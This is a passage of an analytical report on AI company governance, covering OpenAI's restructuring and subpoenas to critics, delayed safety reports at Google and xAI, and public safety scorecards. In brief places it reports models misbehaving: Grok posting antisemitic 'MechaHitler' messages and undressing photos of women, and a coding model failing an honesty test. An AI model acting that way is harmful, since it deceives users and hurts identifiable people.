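The critics did not get most of what they wanted on ownership. The restructuring removed the caps on investor returns and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

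Whether the nonprofit's 26% stake is better than its old terms depends on how much money OpenAI pays out. Press reports in 2023 put its old equity at about 2%, but it was also entitled to everything above the caps. Suppose the caps had taken effect once the company had paid out $1 trillion (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not disclosed the real terms). If OpenAI only ever pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If it pays out $3 trillion, the nonprofit gets about $2 trillion under the old terms and $780 billion under the new ones. In this example, the old terms are better for the nonprofit when payouts exceed about $1.3 trillion, and the caps were designed for very large payouts.

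The warrant makes up some of the difference, but OpenAI has not said how much. The warrant gives the nonprofit extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Calvin and his co-signatories worried that this rewards the nonprofit for speed when its safety committee might need to slow a release.

### The money that depended on it

Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the caps by a deadline. In the court filing quoted in the open letter, OpenAI also said recent investors had the right to withhold promised funds, or to take their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

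A lawsuit from either state could have put that money at risk. If OpenAI's lawyers had seen even a 25% chance that a suit would delay the deal too long, the expected loss on the conditional half of SoftBank's investment alone would have been $5 billion.

OpenAI lost comparatively little by leaving the nonprofit in control. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported that, two days after the May announcement, SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quoted Altman as saying that the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". As the open letter had argued, OpenAI could simplify its shares without giving up nonprofit control.

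### The subpoenas

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company in February 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. In a US civil case, each side can subpoena outsiders for documents relevant to a claim or defence. The lawyers don't need a judge's permission first, but a recipient can object and ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand.

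*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Calvin in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. On 19 August, a process server came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The Midas Project had published a 50-page report called The OpenAI Files, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). OpenAI also pursued the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and several other small groups that opposed the restructuring.

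OpenAI demanded documents about Musk and Meta, Gizmodo reported. It also sought the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for the subpoenas. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that the company wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, told The Decoder that the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them, and that their backers might own stakes in competitors.

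Calvin answered that he had no documents about Musk and Meta to hand over. On 10 October he publicly accused OpenAI on X of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics and to undermine SB 53, the California safety law that Encode was working on. In the thread, which thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes at length, he called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Encode had three full-time employees, so if one spent two months on the subpoenas, it would lose a third of its capacity for that time, while the cost to OpenAI would be negligible.

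Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company that day, writing in a personal capacity. He began by saying that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", Fortune (2025) reported. Kwon denied that OpenAI was suing Encode or Calvin and said it was standard practice for a sheriff to serve subpoenas. He also said that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards.

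### How Musk's case ended

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, unwind the restructuring, and make the company pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. After a three-week trial and about 90 minutes of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once, citing "a substantial amount of evidence".

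The deadlines depended on when the alleged harm took place. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm, but the outcome did not depend on their view.

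Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By July 2026, a separate appeal from xAI over alleged theft of trade secrets had reached that court. OpenAI says on its website that the court has "affirmed" the verdict against Musk, but this could refer to the trial judge, Gonzalez Rogers, accepting it.

### Power over the deal

OpenAI made its concessions to officials who could block its restructuring, and subpoenaed some of the critics who lacked that power. Liability exposure and commercial incentives together explain this well. The officials could threaten OpenAI with a lawsuit and the loss of its funding, and the concessions it made to them mattered little to investors. Critics won nothing on the profit caps or the rights to AGI, which mattered a great deal to investors.

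Agreement with its critics is a poor explanation for OpenAI's concessions. In December 2024, OpenAI complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. When it reversed course in May, it did not explain why that concern had become less important. In his letter to employees, Altman attributes dropping the caps to competition among many companies to build AGI, but for keeping the nonprofit in control he cites only the conversations. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect Altman and the board from a hostile buyer. The November statement by Calvin and his co-signatories cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

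Critics without legal power influenced OpenAI only by persuading officials who had it, and the nonprofits had aimed their arguments at those officials. Encode's general counsel signed the open letter in April, received subpoenas in August, and by November was welcoming part of what he had asked for. The officials kept their power after the deal, because both states can enforce their conditions in court, and California sued OpenAI in 2026 over a separate matter.

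### The case for ordinary litigation

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably argue that the subpoenas had nothing to do with punishing critics. Musk was asking for more than $130 billion and a reversal of the restructuring, and most companies facing those demands would look hard for evidence that his allies were helping him. OpenAI had filed counterclaims against him in April 2025, and proof that he was secretly paying for attacks on the company would have helped its case.

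OpenAI's suspicion of its rivals also had some basis. In December 2024, Meta urged California's attorney general to block the conversion, The News International reported. Evidence at the trial included texts in which Musk and Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. But this evidence doesn't connect either man to Encode or the Midas Project.

Kwon's reason also applies more clearly to Encode than to the Midas Project. Encode had supported Musk in his case, so questions about its links to him were predictable. It is unclear why OpenAI needed a watchdog's correspondence with journalists and lawmakers to find out who funded the group, when a list of donors would have answered O'Leary's question. OpenAI might reply that people can coordinate without exchanging money, which is true, but the same argument would justify demanding almost any critic's emails.

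The full list of recipients would help settle the matter. If OpenAI mostly subpoenaed people who had worked with Musk or taken his side in court, and left out equally harsh critics such as Public Citizen, the ordinary explanation would be much stronger. It would also be stronger if the dates showed that lawyers were following the court's timetable and would have sent the subpoenas in August even if California legislators had not been debating SB 53. Internal emails showing that OpenAI discussed the bill while choosing whom to subpoena would weaken it.

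What OpenAI did with the answers would also help show whether it wanted evidence, since a company that does will press recipients who refuse and use what it finds. On its website, OpenAI still accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through "intermediaries", but the page does not name Encode or the Midas Project among them. If the subpoenas had revealed that Musk funded either group, OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish that there. Even if they turned up no link, that would not make them improper, since lawyers often request documents that turn out not to exist.

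If OpenAI hoped to frighten off its critics, it had limited success. Calvin's thread brought Encode far more attention than a group of its size normally gets, and the Midas Project later challenged OpenAI's compliance with SB 53. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy found that the subpoenas had unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders, some of whom may now hesitate to criticise a company whose nonprofit arm holds $130 billion in stock.

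## Missing safety reports at Google and xAI

The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had no power to block its plans. The people who asked Google and xAI for missing safety reports in 2025 had no more power, because they had only voluntary promises to point to. Each company had released a leading model without a system card, which both call a model card. Google published its first card 22 days after releasing the model, and xAI took 42 days.

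### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Google and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a Google DeepMind executive said the commitments would help establish best practices. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, hoped they would lay the foundation for regulation.

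Four of the promises matter here. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertook:

- to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025;
- to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate";
- to report publicly on a model's capabilities, its limitations and the uses it suits;
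- to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its risks.

The text sets a deadline only for the framework, not for reports on particular models, and it doesn't define deployment. It also lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

Google had made a stricter promise at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). xAI never publicly joined that pledge (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). By omitting safety reports, Google therefore broke a clearer promise than xAI did.

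### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The dates below come mostly from TIME and a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model free to the public as "experimental" | 0 |
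| 2 April | Told Fortune that a safety report was "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that an experimental release did not need one yet | 9 |
| 16 April | Published a short card for the "preview" version | 22 |
| 28 April | Added 17 pages with specific safety evaluations | 34 |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report | About 90 |
| By 29 August | Named some of the outside testers to TIME | 157 |

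Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, defended the missing model card by saying that the release was "experimental". She said that Google had already run safety tests, was releasing the model in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a card at the production launch. But TIME points out that, days earlier, Google had rolled the model out to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

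This defence could excuse the lack of a report for a trial with a few thousand testers, because a model that changes every few weeks would need a new report each time, and most would go unread. It hardly excuses a trial open to anyone with an internet connection. If Google really had finished its tests, it could have published the results on the first day without delaying the release.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he suggested that Google either hadn't finished testing or had a new policy of withholding results until full release. Doshi's account fits the second possibility. The 17-page addition reported "significant", though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking.

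The criticism may have sped Google up a little. Google published the first card while it still called the model a preview, earlier than Doshi had implied, and the evaluations followed 11 days after Bankston's complaint made the news. Google could also have planned to publish at the preview stage all along. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

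Commercial incentive explains the delay better than technical capability, which explains almost none of it. Google wrote the 17 pages within five weeks of release, and nobody has suggested that it needed a new method to do so. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be fast and first. Google also said it would publish a fuller report only "once per model family", which saves work on each version. Bankston objected that a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from.

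### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed it, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the devolved legislatures. The signatories asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timeline for future safety reports, and to state who tested each released model and when.

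Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been examined by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and by the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received the model only after Google released it to the public.

The parliamentarians' strongest criticism concerned the undisclosed testers. PauseAI itself says that Google broke only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but "explicitly violated" the promise to explain who was involved. Late access for the British institute is easier to defend, because the Seoul text lets companies decide when outside evaluations are appropriate and defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. The letter was also slightly unfair to Google because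 it complained of a "minimal" card without mentioning the 17 pages added in April.

Google named four testers in reply to its critics, five months after the launch, but coverage of the reply shows no new definition of deployment and no timetable. The decision rule would predict this, because a timetable could delay every later model and naming testers after a launch would not. The risk of liability also gave Google little reason to go further. Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, had said in 2024 that he would "require" leading developers to share safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly put off its plans to regulate AI.

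Google's delay was not unusual. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Later Gemini releases

Google's record on later releases is mixed. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to do new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities", but it published none with this one.

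When the Midas Project asked why, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

The watchdog suspects that the new Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days before its card appeared, and Google repeated its 2025 behaviour with a shorter gap. The large jump in score makes the suspicion plausible, although a developer can also raise scores by letting the same model reason for longer. Either way, Google published the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on launch day, so it can do this when it chooses to.

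### Grok 4

xAI had less to show than Google. It answered the Seoul deadline of February 2025 with an eight-page draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it missed this one too, as the Midas Project had noticed.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, and Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that he included even China's DeepSeek among the companies that usually publish cards. Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI had been late with a report of its own that year. But their motives matter little, because anyone could check whether a card existed.

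xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed or would appear. Hendrycks did respond, writing on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. If he was right, xAI had already done the harder part of the work by July.

The final framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated 20 August. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4. TIME probably missed the card, since another xAI card dated 26 August refers to it.

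### A limit that lasted six days

In the August framework, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answer when asked a question neutrally with its answer when pressured to lie.

Much of the remaining text commits xAI to little. It lists benchmarks that the company "may" use and information that it "may" publish, and says that xAI "may" shut down a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

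Six days later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, even though its MASK score of 71.9% was far over the limit. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI argued the limit did not apply to a coding model. The argument has some merit, because MASK tests honesty in conversation and a programmer may never put a coding tool in that situation. But the limit as written has no exception for coding models, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says that customers can use the model for general chat.

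xAI wrote a rule, measured a model against it, published the failing score and released the model, which is an unusually clear case of decoupling. The company deserves some credit for publishing the score, since outsiders could not otherwise have caught the breach. In November it released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. The rule may have begun to affect how xAI trained its models, but one narrow pass is weak evidence for that.

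All three companies avoided keeping a promise by relabelling a model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier, and xAI said Grok Code Fast 1 was for coding. Each label was at least partly accurate, but the developer chose it after making the promise, and no outsider had the authority to reject it.

### What else changed that summer

The rivals' criticism came about five weeks before xAI published its framework and model card, but xAI faced other pressure in the same period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published on 17 July, urged xAI to strengthen its draft framework and include evaluations in its next model cards. xAI then did both, at least nominally. The institute had asked Meta for evaluations in almost the same words, though, so the recommendation was hardly specific to Grok 4.

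The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI had committed to signing by mid-July. Any other developer that planned to sign needed a finished framework, but xAI had only a draft.

Government contracts are a weaker explanation for the card. xAI was among the companies seeking defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But a defence ministry could ask for Grok's test results in private, so the prospect of a contract would better explain why xAI tested the model than why it published the results.

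Corporate customers had more use for a public document. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, its page offering the model to cloud customers, says that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than comparable models in Microsoft's own testing and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. It also refers readers to xAI's model card. Microsoft evidently offered the model despite these results, but without the card its customers would have had nothing from xAI to read.

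These pressures all came within a few weeks, so the dates don't distinguish between them. xAI (2025) next revised its framework on 30 December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, and wrote in the introduction that it complied with that law. Liability is the obvious motive here, since the company named the statute itself.

### Too few people or too little interest?

xAI may have been slow because it had few safety staff. It certainly leaned on outsiders. Hendrycks, who answered for its testing, is a director of a separate nonprofit, and the August framework credits experts at SecureBio, RAND and two other organisations with helping to identify the steps in weapons development where Grok should refuse to help. xAI was also in a hurry. At Grok 4's launch, Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported, Musk's team promised a coding model in August and a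 multimodal agent in September, with a video generator to follow. A small team would have struggled to test all of that.

But a model card is a small job compared with training a model. Suppose that it takes four people three weeks and each costs the company $500,000 a year. The bill comes to about $115,000, and Hendrycks's statement implies that xAI had already paid for much of the work. (These figures are invented, but a card could cost ten times as much and still be cheap for a frontier developer.)

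xAI also sped up once it had a format to follow. After the first two cards came xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on 19 September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November, making four cards in 89 days. If staff numbers had been the main obstacle in July, xAI would have had to hire very quickly to manage that.

Low priority explains xAI's record better than a shortage of staff does. The company released Grok Code Fast 1 even though somebody had already run the test and written down the result, so a lack of staff can't explain that case. Low priority may also explain why the team is small, because a company that can afford to train frontier models can afford to hire more safety researchers.

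Agreement with the critics is also a weak explanation for xAI's response. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI since 2014, so he hardly needed Marks or Barak to persuade him that they were real. xAI also kept to its own limit for only six days, and it would probably have done so for longer if it had shared their view of safety reports.

### What reviewers found in 2026

By 2026 xAI was publishing model cards regularly, and critics had begun to focus on their content. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In July the Future of Life Institute still gave the company a failing grade. Its reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but they had to rely on public material because xAI had not returned the institute's survey.

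They also found "gaping holes" in the evaluations, including a lack of data on whether Grok could speed up AI research. Their most serious finding was that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Grok Code Fast 1 was an earlier example of this problem.

The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and xAI published more afterwards. A new framework from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on AI research with two tests, which fills at least part of the gap. In a note added to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's date of 12 August, xAI said it had corrected the results of four tests, including MASK. Correcting errors openly is good practice, but anyone who relied on the first version had a wrong figure for MASK, the test behind xAI's 2025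 honesty limit.

Concern about investors may now give xAI another reason to publish safety reports. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has acquired xAI. WIRED reported that as SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, safety groups including Encode and the Midas Project sent a letter arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. Appealing to investors made sense because xAI had shown little sign of caring what these groups thought.

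### Faults that users could see

xAI could move much faster when its product embarrassed it in public. On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4's release, an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that it had been "too eager to please" and promised a fix. The company apologised for the messages. When it found related problems in Grok 4, it changed the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. All of this had happened by 17 July, while the missing card took another five weeks. The posts offended people who used X every day, whereas few users would have noticed that a card was missing, so concern for reputation accounts for the difference well.

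In January 2026 xAI faced a scandal over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch article from May 2025, which mentioned a recent report that Grok would undress photos of women when asked. This coverage did not prevent the scandal eight months later. xAI may have blocked one way of making such images in the meantime and left another open, but it had ample warning of what people would try.

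These images harm identifiable people, who can complain to the police or sue. Regulators therefore have a much stronger case than they do over a late model card, and the way a company restricts the images can indicate its motive. A company that blocks them everywhere within hours of the first headlines is probably protecting its reputation. If it waits for a regulator to act, or blocks them only in countries where they are illegal, it is more likely trying to limit its liability. Exempting paying subscribers would suggest that it was protecting revenue.

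A lack of technical capability is a poor excuse for the delay in this case. By August 2025, xAI was already using AI filters to detect and refuse narrow categories of questions about biological and chemical weapons. A filter for requests to undress a real person would need different training, but the category is no harder to define. xAI's framework focused instead on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model could have met both of the framework's numerical limits and still produced the images.

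## Public scorecards and the companies they grade

xAI's failing grade in July 2026 came from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024. xAI had not answered the institute's survey that year, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta had ignored the previous survey but answered this one, and it rose from sixth to fourth. Meta may have become safer and xAI less safe, or the institute may simply reward companies for filling in its form. There is some truth in both, and the published grades are detailed enough to show roughly how much.

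### How the index works

The 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment covers the tests a company runs on its models, and current harms covers benchmark scores and the company's record of incidents. The third domain covers the company's safety framework, and the fourth, which the institute calls existential safety, covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The fifth, governance and accountability, is mostly about whistleblowing, and the sixth is information sharing.

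The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers and news reports. They also send each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. They decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters to US grade points (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score.

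| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13), no answers | C+ (2.64), no answers | C+ (2.67), answered | C+ (2.66), answered |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32), no answers | C (2.10), answered | C+ (2.31), answered | C (2.28), answered |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55), no answers | C- (1.76), no answers | C (2.08), answered | C (2.01), answered |
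| Meta | F (0.65), no answers | D (1.06), no answers | D (1.10), no answers | D+ (1.32), answered |
| xAI | D- (0.75), answered | D (1.23), answered | D (1.17), answered | F (0.65), no answers |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11), answered | F (0.62), answered | D (1.12), answered | D- (0.88), answered |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37), no answers | D (1.02), no answers | F (0.47), no answers |
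| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98), no answers | D- (0.87), no answers |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33), no answers |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03 points, and the institute still calls the new score a C+ in its text. In December 2025, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth.

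Some large score changes are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved, although the company never answered a survey. The institute changed its method between editions, using 42 indicators at first, then 33, 35 and 37. The panel also changed, from seven reviewers to six, eight and then seven. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in a company's score came from new reviewers.

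### What happened to Meta and xAI

xAI had answered the survey in all three earlier editions, so 2026 was the first time it failed to take part. Information sharing had been its best domain each time.

Answering the institute's survey directly affects a company's grade because participation itself counts. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), took one grade step off the transparency domain for companies that didn't engage with the survey. A step is 0.3 or 0.4 points in one of six domains, so the penalty lowered the overall score by at most 0.07 points. In 2026, participation was one of ten indicators in information sharing, with no set weight. Answers also affect the grade indirectly by giving reviewers material to grade in several other domains.

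One way to check how much this mattered is to remove information sharing from the index altogether. Meta's overall score of 1.10 in December 2025 is an average of six domains, so its total was 6.6 points. It got a D- for information sharing, which is worth between 0.7 and 1.0. That leaves between 5.6 and 5.9 points for the other five domains, or about 1.15 each. The same calculation for its closest competitors gives these estimates:

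| Company | December 2025, all domains | December 2025, without information sharing | July 2026, all domains | July 2026, without information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | about 1.15 | 1.32 | about 1.28 |
| xAI | 1.17 | about 0.98 | 0.65 | about 0.55 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | about 0.98 | 0.88 | about 0.83 |

Without the information sharing domain, Meta would have ranked fourth in both editions, so its rise from sixth place reflects its disclosures more than its conduct. The domain includes indicators besides the survey, such as whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models, so the survey may not account for the whole difference.

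Meta improved a little elsewhere. Reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing and with strong analysis of how its models could cause harm. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The institute had just added one indicator on safety incidents and one on military use to that domain, so the fall may partly reflect the new method.

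xAI's decline is harder to put down to the missing survey, because it lost about 0.4 points even without information sharing. Its governance grade fell from D to F. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which is also the subject of 16 of the survey's questions, so saying nothing probably hurt xAI there too. But its grades for risk assessment and its safety framework also fell, and reviewers could judge both from public documents. They had substantive complaints about those documents, including the missing link between test results and release decisions.

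Another rough check comes from the four other companies that have started answering the survey since the first edition. All four scored higher when they did. Scores were often rising anyway, so it is fairer to compare each company's change in score with the changes at companies that didn't start or stop answering in that edition.

| Company that started answering | Edition | Its change in score | Average change among the others | Difference |
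|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | +0.78 | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | +0.03 | +0.27 | -0.24 |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | +0.32 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Meta | July 2026 | +0.22 | -0.17 | +0.39 |

Results this varied from only four companies can't establish that answering raises a score. Anthropic came first twice without answering, while xAI answered in July 2025 and still got zero for risk assessment.

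### What companies disclose when they answer

The survey has produced information that outsiders would struggle to find elsewhere. In 2026, Google told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the summary model card did not mention them. This matters to anyone who relies on a model card to describe the model they are using.

OpenAI also updated the public on its exit contracts, two years after it dropped the terms that Vox had exposed. It said it now uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases, where the employee and the company promise not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public statements, but not reports to regulators or within the company.

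A candid answer can also hurt the company that gives it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work on its latest model only after many of its staff had started using it. The Future of Life Institute then recommended, reasonably, that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. But a rival with the same practice could have avoided the criticism by leaving the question blank, which gives companies a reason to answer selectively.

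More disclosure can raise a company's grade without establishing how the company behaves in practice, as Meta's case shows. Meta keeps its full whistleblowing policy private, but it told the institute that all its staff can read the policy and that a public code of conduct summarises it. Reviewers could assess the policy from the details Meta supplied, and the institute called its quality "reasonable". Meta's governance grade rose from D to D+, even though the institute also reported that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other cases.

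The institute cannot verify most of what companies tell it and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It has also made some clerical mistakes. Google answered that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the reviewers' sheet lists implementation as still in progress. The appendix also appears to print Google's answer about changes to Gemini in OpenAI's column. Mistakes like these probably didn't change the overall grades much, but they are a good reason to read the companies' answers as well as the scores.

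### Other scorecards

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure, which makes it easier to interpret. Developers get one point for each of 100 items they make public, such as the sources of their training data. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for the information themselves, and the average score was 37 out of 100.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to submit reports for the second edition of their index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024). The average score rose to 58, and developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items during the process. Because the researchers could see which information was new, this is good evidence that a rater can get companies to publish more. It doesn't show whether the companies trained or tested their models any differently.

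*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the average score had fallen to 40. Part of the fall comes from the researchers changing the items and adding companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They suggest that large developers in the middle of the table avoid the embarrassment of a very low score and have little reason to aim for a high one.

xAI and the image company Midjourney came last in that edition, with 14 points each. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C for information sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind. The two indexes cover different kinds of information, and Stanford's asks much more about training data and computing power. Still, a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of how open xAI was.

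SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates the text of safety frameworks. Its study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Much of the shortfall is therefore hard to blame on technical difficulty, since at least one competitor has already adopted each of those practices, if only on paper. The remaining 48% would require practices that no company has yet adopted, and some of those may be hard to carry out.

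A rating based only on a framework's text can't detect decoupling, where a company's practice departs from its written policy. Combining several scorecards only partly solves this problem, because they share material. The first AI Safety Index used results from Stanford's index, and the July 2025 edition took its assessment of safety frameworks from SaferAI, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged. By 2026 the institute's own reviewers were grading the frameworks, but they still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. When these raters agree that a framework is weak, their judgments shouldn't be treated as fully independent.

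### How companies have replied

In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI engaged with the survey's questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. The survey's length, 85 questions, may explain some of this reluctance. OpenAI answered the next edition, which the institute had cut to 34 questions.

Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called participation in the December 2025 survey "a win for transparency" and said five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Three of them had already answered in July, so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

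Companies rarely dispute particular grades in public. OpenAI responded to coverage of the December 2025 edition with a general statement about its safety research and its testing with outside experts, without saying whether it thought its C+ was unfair.

Mistral, the French developer that came last in the index in 2026, challenged its method. It argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mistral said that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. It also said it was risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

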